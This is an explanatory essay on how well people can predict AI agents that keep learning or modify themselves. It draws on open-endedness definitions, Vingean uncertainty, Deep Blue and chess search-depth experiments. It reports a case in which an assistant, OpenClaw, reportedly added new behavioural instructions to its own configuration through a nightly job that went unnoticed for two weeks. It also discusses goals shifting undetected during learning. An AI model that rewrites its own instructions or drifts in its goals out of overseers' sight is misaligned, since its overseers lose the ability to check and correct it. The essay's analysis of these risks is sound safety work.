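# Predicting agents that keep learning, and what testing them can establish

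## Learning agents, open-endedness and what it means to predict behaviour

In computer science, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that reads a bug report and edits the code. Before relying on an agent, people usually run it on test cases, read its program if they can, or simulate what it would do. Some agents keep changing after that. They store what worked, train on new data or rewrite parts of their own program, so a month later they may act differently than they did when people examined them. How much of that later behaviour can people predict by working out possible futures a few steps ahead or by running a limited number of tests? The question is old (Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about learning machines in 1960), but it has become practical now that companies sell agents that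 keep learning from their users.

### From a fixed policy to an agent that edits itself

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given what it has observed. A learning agent is a system whose policy changes with its experience. On a machine with two buttons that pay out at unknown rates, "always press left" is a fixed policy. An agent that tries each button once, and then presses whichever has the higher average payout so far, is a learning agent. Its hundredth press depends on the first ninety-nine payouts, which haven't happened yet when someone reads its instructions before it starts.

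One could object that the second agent never changed its rule, since it always follows "press whichever has paid more". Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) take more or less this view in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as a function from histories (everything it has done and observed) to probabilities over actions, and they see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Learning is then a way of describing that function. One picks a set of simpler policies, here "always left" and "always right", and describes the agent as switching among them. A continual learner never stops switching. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many such descriptions, so whether something counts as learning depends partly on the set one picks.

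*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same group, is closer to engineering. Real computers cannot hold an unlimited history, so the paper gives the agent a finite internal state s, which includes its weights and memory. A policy π maps the state to an action, and an update function u produces the next state from the old state, the last action and the new observation. The update function can include everything that people call learning. Someone who has π, u and the current state can compute the next action, but predicting the hundredth also requires the observations in between, which come from the world and depend partly on what the agent did.

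Learning can change several parts of an agent, but many agents have a fixed policy. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) criticises the fact that agents trained by trial and reward typically stop learning once they are in use. Most agents built on language models also run with frozen parameters (the numerical weights set by training). As *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out, these agents can adapt only through their input, which includes any memory they keep.

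An agent's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored verdicts and corrections from its own work in an external memory. With Mistral Large and no weight updates, its success rate on a single try reached 2.6 times that of a baseline with static retrieval.

Other agents keep training. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes a personal assistant that turns each day's interactions into weight updates while its user is idle, although the test covered only four days with a synthetic user. The code-editor company Cursor similarly trains its Tab model, which suggests code as people type, on data from real users. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor also trained its coding agent Composer this way, found through monitoring that the training had shifted how the agent edited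 code, and changed the reward to stabilise that behaviour.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model agents that edit themselves by giving every action two parts, something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. They use a strict notion of self-modification that excludes Q-learning, a standard method that revises its estimates of how good each action is as rewards arrive, because one overall policy governs the revising. The Gödel machine does count, since Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

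Self-modification in the broader sense is any change that an agent makes to its own code, parameters, memory or tools. This is the sense that matters to someone who has just tested an agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the change must persist and alter the policy, so following an instruction during one conversation is not enough. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent change in an assistant called OpenClaw, which reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the drift two weeks later.

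### Open-endedness

An open-ended system is one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The definition in current use comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be scientific papers, programs or the successive policies of an agent in training. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts builds a model from them and uses it to predict artifact number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss, a measure of how wrong that prediction is, and E for the expected value. The system shows novelty if

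for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: freeze the observer's model at any moment, and however badly it predicts some later artifact, it will predict a still later one worse. The system is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, a longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

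A walker on a number line is one of the simplest examples. The walker starts at 0 and tosses a fair coin at each step, moving one unit right on heads and one unit left on tails. The artifacts are the walker's positions. The observer's best guess for any later position is the last one seen. If the loss is the squared error, each unseen toss adds exactly 1 to the expected loss, so E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t. An observer who stops watching at step 10 has an expected loss of 1 for step 11, 10 for step 20 and 100 for step 110. An observer who watches until step 100 has an expected loss of 10 for step 110. Both conditions hold, so the walk is open-ended by this definition.

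A frozen predictor of an open-ended system fails in the long run by definition, so no experiment is needed to show it, and reporting it as a finding only restates the definition. Novelty requires that for any future artifact, there is a later one on which the frozen predictor has a higher expected loss. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that the expected loss keeps reaching new highs forever.

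The result is also weaker than it sounds, because it allows the artifacts between two records to be easy to predict and the records themselves to stay below a ceiling. If we replace the walker with a lamp that switches between on and off with probability one tenth at each step, the inequalities, taken literally, still hold. When the observer's forecast is scored by the squared error of the stated probability, the expected loss is 0.09 one step ahead, about 0.15 two steps ahead and 0.247 ten steps ahead. It keeps rising as the forecast looks further ahead, but never reaches 0.25, the loss from always answering "fifty-fifty".

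Evidence is needed to establish whether a given system is open-ended, for whom, and for how long. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, who could learn from its play and still lose to its later versions. Such a program would offer nothing new to an oracle that already knew perfect play. AdA, an agent that learned across 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated world, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues judged that the large general-purpose models of 2024 were not open-ended, because a model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot endlessly surprise an observer who can model that dataset. They granted that periodic retraining and the use of context weaken this argument.

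The definition leaves almost entirely open whether an open-ended system is safe. Sheth and colleagues conclude from it that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits anyone's ability to anticipate harm. The unpredictability follows, in the sense just described, but the limit on anticipating harm needs a further premise about what counts as harm. An observer who left at the start can say little about the walker's exact position at step 110, but knows for certain that it is an even number. If standing on an odd number at an even step were the only harmful outcome, that observer could rule it out forever. If the harmful outcome were straying more than 50 units from the start, the observer could predict with growing confidence that it would happen. So the same open-ended process can be safe or dangerous depending on what counts as harm. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge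 this when they discuss alignment. Their condition for a certificate that later fails is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a measure of human values.

Capability is also missing. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent may generate novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything, which describes the walker well. They propose to measure the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward, and to call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising that minimum in proportion to time. The two-button machine fails this test because choosing between two buttons never takes more than one bit, however much an agent learns about the payouts. One environment that passes has an infinite row of switches, each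 with an unknown value that is negative on average. An agent there can always earn more by finding more switches worth turning on.

### What there is to predict

"Predicting the agent" can mean at least four different things, and they vary a great deal in difficulty.

| Target | For the button agent | For an agent that repairs software |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Which button will it press now? | Which file will it open next? |
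| The result | How much will it have earned after 1,000 presses? | Will the program pass its tests? |
| A property | Does it ever press a third, forbidden button? | Does it ever delete the backups? |
| The course of learning | Will it settle on one button, and when? | Which skills will it have in six months? |

Suppose that both buttons pay one coin half the time. Nobody can say which button the agent will favour at press 700, but its earnings after 1,000 presses will almost certainly be between 450 and 550 coins. It is even easier to predict that the agent will never press the forbidden button, because reading the agent's rule shows that it includes only the other two. Nobody can read a large neural network's rule in this way, so a property of the form "never does X" becomes the hardest kind to confirm. No number of trials without a violation can prove it, though a single violation disproves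 it, and no general method can decide such properties for every possible program.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a wider notion of predictability that fits all of these. It proposes forecasting "validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as success or safety, rather than the full behaviour. It defines an indicator's unpredictability relative to the forecaster's resources, as the lowest expected loss that any predictor from a given family can achieve at a given distance into the future with a given budget of data and computing power.

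They illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. A simple formula based on how winding the road is forecasts the first car's failures well, and one based on fog does the same for the second. Forecasting the failures of the next two requires both facts, and no simple formula works for the last two. A passenger would reasonably prefer one of the first two cars, because they would know when to stay at home. Some loss may also remain for even the best possible predictor. If an outcome is good with probability 0.7 and nothing distinguishes the cases in advance, the best forecast still has an expected squared error of 0.21.

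Under this definition, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out. The paper therefore calls for good performance as well as predictability, and for finding a system's "validity envelope", the set of conditions under which a forecaster can expect it to work. This is a more modest aim than certifying that the system always works. The drawback for a learning agent is that the envelope may move as the agent changes.

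### Two bounded tools: lookahead and testing

Bounded lookahead means working out possible futures up to a fixed number of steps and estimating the rest. Board games are the clearest example. A game tree has the current position at its root, a branch for every legal move, and further branches for every reply. People measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Hardly any interesting game has a tree small enough to search to the end, so a program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without searching further. A crude one for chess adds up the values of a player's pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9, and subtracts the opponent's total.

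Minimax is the procedure that carries these estimates back to the root. At White's turns it takes the highest value among the branches, and at Black's turns the lowest, on the assumption that Black plays to hurt White. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. Directly after White's move the evaluation function gives +3 for A, which wins a knight, and 0 for B. Searching further gives these values, all from White's side:

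| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation after two plies | Best for White after three plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | −6 | +4 |
| A | second | +3 | +5 |
| B | first | +1 | +2 |
| B | second | 0 | +1 |

A program that searches one ply compares +3 with 0 and plays A. At two plies, Black's first reply wins White's queen in return for the knight, so A is worth −6, the lower of −6 and +3. B is worth 0, so the program plays B. At three plies, White has an answer to that reply. A is now worth +4 and B +1, so the program plays A again. The evaluation function is the same at all three depths. Each extra ply takes much more computation, however. With thirty legal moves in every position, a rough figure for chess, two plies lead to 900 positions and six plies to 729 million.

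To apply lookahead to a learning agent, a forecaster likewise needs rules for how the agent and its surroundings change at each step, and an estimate of whatever lies beyond the last step. The rules of chess are known exactly, but for an agent in use they include its update function and every response it will get from its surroundings.

Finite evaluation, which means running a limited set of tests before deciding to use or change a system, does not need such rules. The testers can treat the system as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. But their results cover only the histories they tried, starting from the agent's state at the time. A hundred trials with a fresh button agent are good evidence about its early presses but rather poor evidence about its ten-thousandth.

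Chess also has a standard way of turning a finite record into a forecast. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players gives the expected score between them, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For players with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 per game. If a program is rated 1,800 when it searches three plies and 1,600 when it searches two, the three-ply version should score 0.76 per game against the two-ply version, or 76 points in 100 games. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula does not distinguish between these results or predict any of the moves.

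After each game, the rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a constant of 20, the weaker program gains about 15 points if it wins a game in which its expected score was 0.24. A player who is learning fast will therefore be stronger than their rating shows until they have played enough new games.

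## Why a stronger player's result is easier to predict than its moves

An Elo rating predicts a score without predicting any moves, and for a very strong player this may be the only kind of forecast people can make. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess machine IBM built in the 1990s. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, reports that it lost 4–2 to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and that an improved version beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov and couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone.

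### The Deep Blue argument

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia with many articles on AI safety, gives an argument that we can write in three lines:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue, by making the predicted moves.
2. Deep Blue's programmers could not play as well as Deep Blue.
3. Therefore they could not predict every move of Deep Blue.

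The programmers could not build a strong player and still predict its moves. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) considers the alternative of storing a good move for every position. Chess has far too many positions for that, and a machine that played its programmers' choices would have been no stronger than they were. So the programmers wrote a search. In three minutes it covered all lines to an average depth of about 12 plies, followed some lines much further, and scored positions with an evaluation function of about 8,000 features.

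Vinge's principle is the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions but fairly sure of their result. This sounds odd because people usually predict an outcome by working through the steps that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains it with the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if your friend lived in another part of town. You only need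 to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster. Because Yudkowsky is a weak player, he would predict the same move for both of them in any position: the best one he could find himself. His belief changes only his prediction of how the game will end, by leading him to give a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

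One reader objected that a thermostat shows the same pattern. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are inside. The objection seems right, and it makes the pattern less mysterious. The result of any process that keeps correcting towards a target will be easier to predict than its individual actions, as long as the process is strong enough to counter the disturbances it meets. A small heater, for example, won't keep a house at 20°C in a very cold winter.

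A chess player's moves become harder to predict the stronger the player is than the forecaster. The result can still be easy to predict if the player is also much stronger than the opponent. A player rated 1,000 Elo points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.997 per game. When the players are equal, a forecaster who understands neither player's moves can't do much better than predict an even score. Deep Blue's programmers could be as sure in 1996 as in 1997 that it would play to win against Kasparov, but it lost the first match and won the second. Its scores correspond to a deficit of 120 Elo points in 1996 and a lead of 58 in 1997, although six games per match are too few to measure either figure well.

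*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites work by Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between a chess program's Elo rating and its search depth. A designer can use this relation to estimate how well an improved program will perform before building it.

### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to separate predicting a player's moves from predicting its result. Suppose you play against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. At every turn, your forecast is the same for RandomBlue as for Deep Blue. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

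A made-up game shows how this is possible. Deep Blue has to make ten decisions, and the opponent's replies are forced. Each decision is between two moves, one that keeps the win and one that loses. You can't tell which is which, so you give each move a probability of 50%. But you know Deep Blue's record, and you are 95% sure that it will find the right move all ten times. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin for each decision, so its chance of winning is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. You therefore give the same probabilities for both players' moves, but give Deep Blue a much higher chance of winning.

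A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not be in this position. By the chain rule of probability,

P(m₁, m₂, …, m₁₀) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(m₁₀ | m₁, …, m₉),

where m₁ is the first move, m₂ the second, and so on. If two players have the same probabilities at every turn, they have the same probability of playing any complete sequence, and the rules of the game settle who wins each sequence. In the example there are 1,024 sequences. Your forecasts give each of them a probability of 1/1,024, and only one of them wins.

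The unlimited reasoner would work out which sequence that is and raise its probability to 95%. RandomBlue, drawing from the corrected probabilities, would then also win 95% of its games. You can't make this correction because you don't know which sequence to raise. You do know that Deep Blue will probably find the winning moves, whatever they are, but no list of probabilities for single moves can express that. Arbital attributes this to a lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to know everything that follows from what one already knows, which no real forecaster has.

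This also answers a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* who compared Kasparov to a pinball machine, where nobody can follow the ball but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Another reader replied that you can work out where the ball will end up from the odds of it bouncing left or right at each bumper. To predict Kasparov's result, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the odds of each of his moves.

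A surprising move should change your forecast of the result in opposite directions for the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it chose that move over all the ones you thought better, so it has probably found something you missed and you should expect to do worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a move that you rightly thought bad, and you should expect to win sooner.

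Reading a surprising move as a sign of strength is only safe if the machine is working properly. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made an unorthodox move that, according to the writer Nate Silver, Kasparov took as a sign of superior intelligence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston adds that the designers later traced the move to a bug. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) gives a similar account from a book by Hsu, one of the builders. In that account, outside analysts disagreed over whether a move was weak or part of an indirect strategy, but a bug had stopped the machine from playing the move it had calculated to be best. Kasparov won the first game but never beat the machine again.

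### A proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the Deep Blue argument from chess to every domain. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know those objectives. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

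Being able to predict an agent's decisions implies being as smart as the agent only if the person predicts them by unaided thought. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states this condition as "without machine aid". A reader there asks why nobody could work through Deep Blue's program with pen and paper. In principle somebody could, but during the 1997 match the machine examined 126 million positions per second on average in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A person examining one position per second without stopping would need roughly 720 years to do the same search. A second Deep Blue would need three minutes, and someone who read the next move off its screen would have predicted it without being any better at chess.

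Even a copy of a player does not predict its moves perfectly. Campbell and colleagues note that Deep Blue's parallel search was non-deterministic because timing and the division of work among its processors varied. Two runs from the same position could therefore produce different moves. To predict a learning agent, a copy would also need the observations that the agent has yet to receive.

The proof also rules out only perfect prediction, so its conclusion holds even if the forecaster misses just one decision. A forecaster who guesses each of Deep Blue's moves correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, would get all 40 moves of a game right only about 13% of the time, and might still be a much weaker player if the mistakes came at decisive moments. But this forecaster would still know a lot about Deep Blue's play, getting 38 of 40 moves right on average, and a shallower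 search often chooses the same move as a deeper one. A forecaster can also rule out actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an AI "weakly predictable" in a situation if an observer can prove that at least one of its options is not the best, so that a competent agent would avoid it.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, and he quotes several writers who expect to do much better. Nick Bostrom suggested that knowing the values of a superintelligence's creators would help us predict a lot about the world it would make. Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarse-grained level even though nobody has a shortcut for computing their details.

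The argument fails in small, closed domains because it assumes that the forecaster is the weaker player. Many people play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better than they do. They may still be unable to predict a perfect opponent's first move, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play. But this uncertainty doesn't come from the opponent being smarter, and it doesn't affect the result.

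Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". As with the button agent and its forbidden button, people can sometimes rule out an action without knowing which one the agent will choose. Someone who has checked the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves can be confident that the program will never move a bishop like a knight, however surprising its play. Yampolskiy's conclusion needs the further premise that nobody can establish safety without predicting every action. He may be right that no complex system is ever 100% safe, but if so, the same is true of systems that are no smarter than people.

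### Checking the aim instead of the actions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from Deep Blue, that the designers of a general intelligence would have to specify good behaviour by its results, with a rule such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". Engineers of a nuclear reactor list what could go wrong inside it and make each failure harmless, but nobody could write such a list for a general intelligence working in thousands of situations its designers never imagined. A rule about results works only if the system itself predicts the consequences of its actions. Its safety is therefore harder to check, because "we must verify what the system is trying to do" instead of checking that it behaves safely in every context.

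They admit that this puts the engineer in an awkward position, like someone who promises that an aeroplane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They answer that no other kind of guarantee may be possible for a general intelligence, and that people will need a way to tell a trustworthy assurance from pure hope.

In *Pessimism about AI Safety* (2023), Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that verifying what a system is trying to do is any easier than predicting its behaviour. They agree that people don't need to predict every output, only whether the outcomes will belong to some acceptable set, such as those in which humanity survives. Appealing to the system's goal helps only if people can know the goal, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see problems with that whatever "goal" is taken to mean.

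A goal can be a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. In that case, nobody can know the goal without already knowing the behaviour. A goal that the system picked up in training may not be what the trainers wanted. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may have learned to prefer red floors, and may start painting floors red once somebody gives it paint. Engineers would know a goal they had built in by hand, but the systems most likely to become generally intelligent don't have goals of that kind.

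This is a serious objection to using Deep Blue as a model for agents that acquire their goals in training. Deep Blue's programmers built and tuned its evaluation function themselves, and the rules of chess define a win. But the objection goes too far if it means that people can never have good evidence about a goal they didn't build in. The airport passenger can't inspect the driver's mind either, but has evidence from their friendship and the driver's past behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede too much when they grant that knowing a built-in goal would solve the prediction problem. Deep Blue had a built-in goal, and the bug still made it play a move that it had not judged best.

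They go on to suggest a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability: if a simpler system can easily predict another system, then the other one is arguably not very intelligent. Their main argument for this is about an agent's predictions of itself:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a method existed that could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent agent will act safely, the agent could use the method to predict with certainty the results of its own deliberation that matter for safety.
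3. Therefore no such method exists.

The claim that the agent could use the method assumes that the method must be simpler than the agent and that the agent can run anything sufficiently simpler than itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that someone might build a predictor that is more complex than the agent without being generally intelligent, or an agent that cannot run the method on itself, but they don't find either promising. They say they have no argument from first principles for the claim about deliberation, but they find it intuitive that an agent has to go through the reasons for and against an action to learn what it will decide.

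*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper on a related question, gives some grounds for doubting this intuition. A player who predicts that they will lose a match considers evidence, such as the opponent's strength, while a player who decides to lose considers what would be good about losing. If these are different kinds of reasons, an agent might have good evidence about what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons for deciding. For example, the chess program could run the proof that it never makes an illegal move, and so predict one feature of its next move with certainty before choosing the move. Being unable to predict a general agent's whole decision therefore doesn't rule out a safety proof for it. The example doesn't show that such a proof is possible, though, because harm is much harder to define than an illegal move.

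Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions. People make such predictions about themselves all the time, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Because the stakes are so high, they reasonably ask for probabilistic methods with provable error margins, but they know of no reliable ones for such systems. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that whatever controls a system must have the same structure as that system, and so might be just as dangerous. This reading seems too strong, since a thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring one number.

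The trade-off holds only when a forecaster less capable than the agent tries to predict its exact actions. A player that chooses its moves by rolling dice is as hard to predict as any player can be, but it plays terribly. Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* describes an observer, Bob, who can predict Alice only by asking what would serve her goals, because she knows everything he knows and more. If Bob becomes smarter than Alice, he can work out her actions directly and no longer needs to reason from her goals. Demski gives the example of ants, which seem simply to find the food in a house until an observer learns how they do it.

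### When the player keeps learning

To predict an agent's result, we need to know its goal and that it is competent enough to reach it. Between Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, its engineers redesigned its evaluation function and more than doubled the number of its chess chips, and they knew that the new machine would still play to win. A learning agent changes after people have made their forecast. If it only gets better at pursuing the same goal, the forecast becomes more reliable. But learning can also change the agent's goal, and then the extra competence makes the expected result less likely. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same problem, since by Vinge's principle it must approve a smarter successor without knowing exactly what that successor will do.

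A change of goal may be hard to notice from the outside. If the driver takes an unexpected turn, the passenger can't tell whether the driver has learned a shortcut, made a mistake or decided to go somewhere else. Kasparov had the same difficulty with the odd move in the first game. An observer who relies on knowing the goal because they can't predict individual actions has little basis for interpreting a strange one, and may not learn that the goal has changed until the result is wrong.

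## What a shallower search can tell about a deeper one

Someone who can't predict a stronger player's moves may still be able to predict that the player will win. Researchers can test both kinds of prediction in chess by using copies of one program as the weaker and stronger players. If one copy searches eight plies and another searches nine, with the same evaluation function, they differ only in how far they look ahead. Matches between them show how much the extra ply improves results. Comparing their choices in the same positions shows how often the shallower copy would have predicted the deeper one's move.

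### How much one more ply is worth

Ken Thompson ran the first experiment of this kind in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He played versions of Belle that differed by one ply against each other, 20 games per match, at depths from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. A second experiment in 1983, with 300 games at four to nine plies, gave 217. By the Elo formula, a 246-point advantage gives the deeper version an expected score of about 80%, and a 217-point advantage about 78%. Other researchers found gains of 195 to 232 points per ply with four other programs.

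Almost everyone had expected the gain to shrink as the search got deeper, and Belle's results showed little sign of this. But Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that the matches were far too short to settle the question. By his method, if the deeper version scores 15 points in 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true expected score runs from 56% to 94%, which is a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points.

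Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. He then ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. The results below are for the version that searched deeper in each match.

| Plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
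| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain halved, from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth, and the expected score fell from about 73% to 62%. The memo covers 17,150 games, including 2,500 between identical copies to check that the opening moves were fair to both sides. Heinz later published a version with 24,000 games, 3,000 per match, in which the gain also fell from 169 to 84.

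Draws account for most of the decline. The deeper version lost about one game in nine at almost every depth, but it drew more games and won fewer as depth increased. Even at 12 plies against 11, it won three quarters of the games that had a winner. So the forecast "the deeper version won't lose" was right almost nine times in ten throughout, while the accuracy of "the deeper version will win" fell from more than half to about a third.

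Later tests gave similar results. Ferreira (2013) found diminishing returns with the engine Houdini at depths of up to 20 plies. Hobbyists often double the thinking time instead of adding a ply. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm had the engine Komodo 9.3 play itself in matches of 3,000 games, and another poster there gives the gains as 144 Elo points for the first doubling and 133 for the second. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) estimates that doubling a top engine's speed gains almost nothing today, compared with about 70 points in the past. This is only one person's estimate, but it fits the growing share of draws. Two players who never lose will score 50% against each other even if they choose quite different moves.

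Comparing search depths between programs is risky. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that an engine reporting a depth of 20 has searched promising lines further than that and unpromising ones less far. Heinz's versions of Fritz also searched unevenly, so twelve plies in Fritz 6 are not the same amount of lookahead as twelve plies in another program.

### How often a deeper search changes its move

In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn let Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded which move it preferred after each ply. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, on the 343 positions left after he removed duplicates. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, both programs still changed their preferred move at each ply in about 16% of searches. Between 30% and 50% of the new choices were moves the program had not preferred at any shallower depth.

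A forecaster who could search one ply less than the player would therefore predict about 84% of its moves. What if the player searches four plies further? Suppose that changes at different plies are independent and that the program never returns to a move it has dropped. The two searches then agree with probability

0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.50.

The true figure is probably higher, because programs often return to an earlier choice. In the first section's example, White preferred A at one ply, B at two and A again at three. This can happen when several moves have nearly equal scores and the preferred one depends on which side makes the last move in the search.

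Heinz gives the counts in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*. DarkThought changed its move in 57 of the 343 positions at ply 13 and in 47 at ply 14. In 12 of those 47, it went back to the move it had preferred at ply 12. These 12 positions are in both counts but had the same move at ply 14 as at ply 12, so the move differed between those plies in at most 57 + 47 − 24 = 80 positions. The ply-12 and ply-14 searches therefore agreed in at least 77% of positions, whereas the calculation that assumes independent changes and no returns gives 72%. For Crafty, the corresponding figures are 80% and 72%.

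Changes probably also cluster in difficult positions. When a player has to recapture a queen, the best move is usually the same at every depth. Suppose that the best move never changes in half of all positions and changes with probability 32% at each ply in the other half. The average chance of a change is still 16% per ply, but now 61% of positions keep the same move through all four added plies. Agreement could fall below 50% only if changes were less likely in positions where the move had already changed, and the frequent returns to earlier moves suggest the opposite.

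Longer forecasts depend on whether the 16% stays constant at greater depths. Heinz saw no conclusive trend, but with 343 positions the margin of error is about four percentage points, large enough to hide a slow decline. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies and also searched 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. He found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

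This makes a large difference over many plies. If the chance stayed at 16% and the program never returned to an earlier move, 3% of choices would be unchanged after 20 more plies. If the chance instead started at 16% and shrank by a tenth with each ply (a rate chosen for illustration), 23% would be unchanged.

In Heinz's matches, the gains from 8 plies to 12 add up to 415 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 92% for the deeper search. So the shallower search might choose the same move as the deeper one in at least half of all positions and still score only about 8 points in 100 games. This comparison is rough, because the agreement figures come from Crafty and DarkThought and the Elo gains from Fritz 6, at somewhat different depths. Heinz's memo also has no match between 12 and 8 plies, so the 92% relies on adding the gains from separate matches.

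A neural network that plays without searching gives more direct evidence. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that such a network chose the same move as Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, in 56% of ordinary test positions, and one of Stockfish's top three moves in 79%. Yet it finished a tournament behind two versions of Stockfish deliberately weakened to levels 3 and 4 out of 20. Its rating in very fast games on the website Lichess was about average, higher than those of 48.5% of players.

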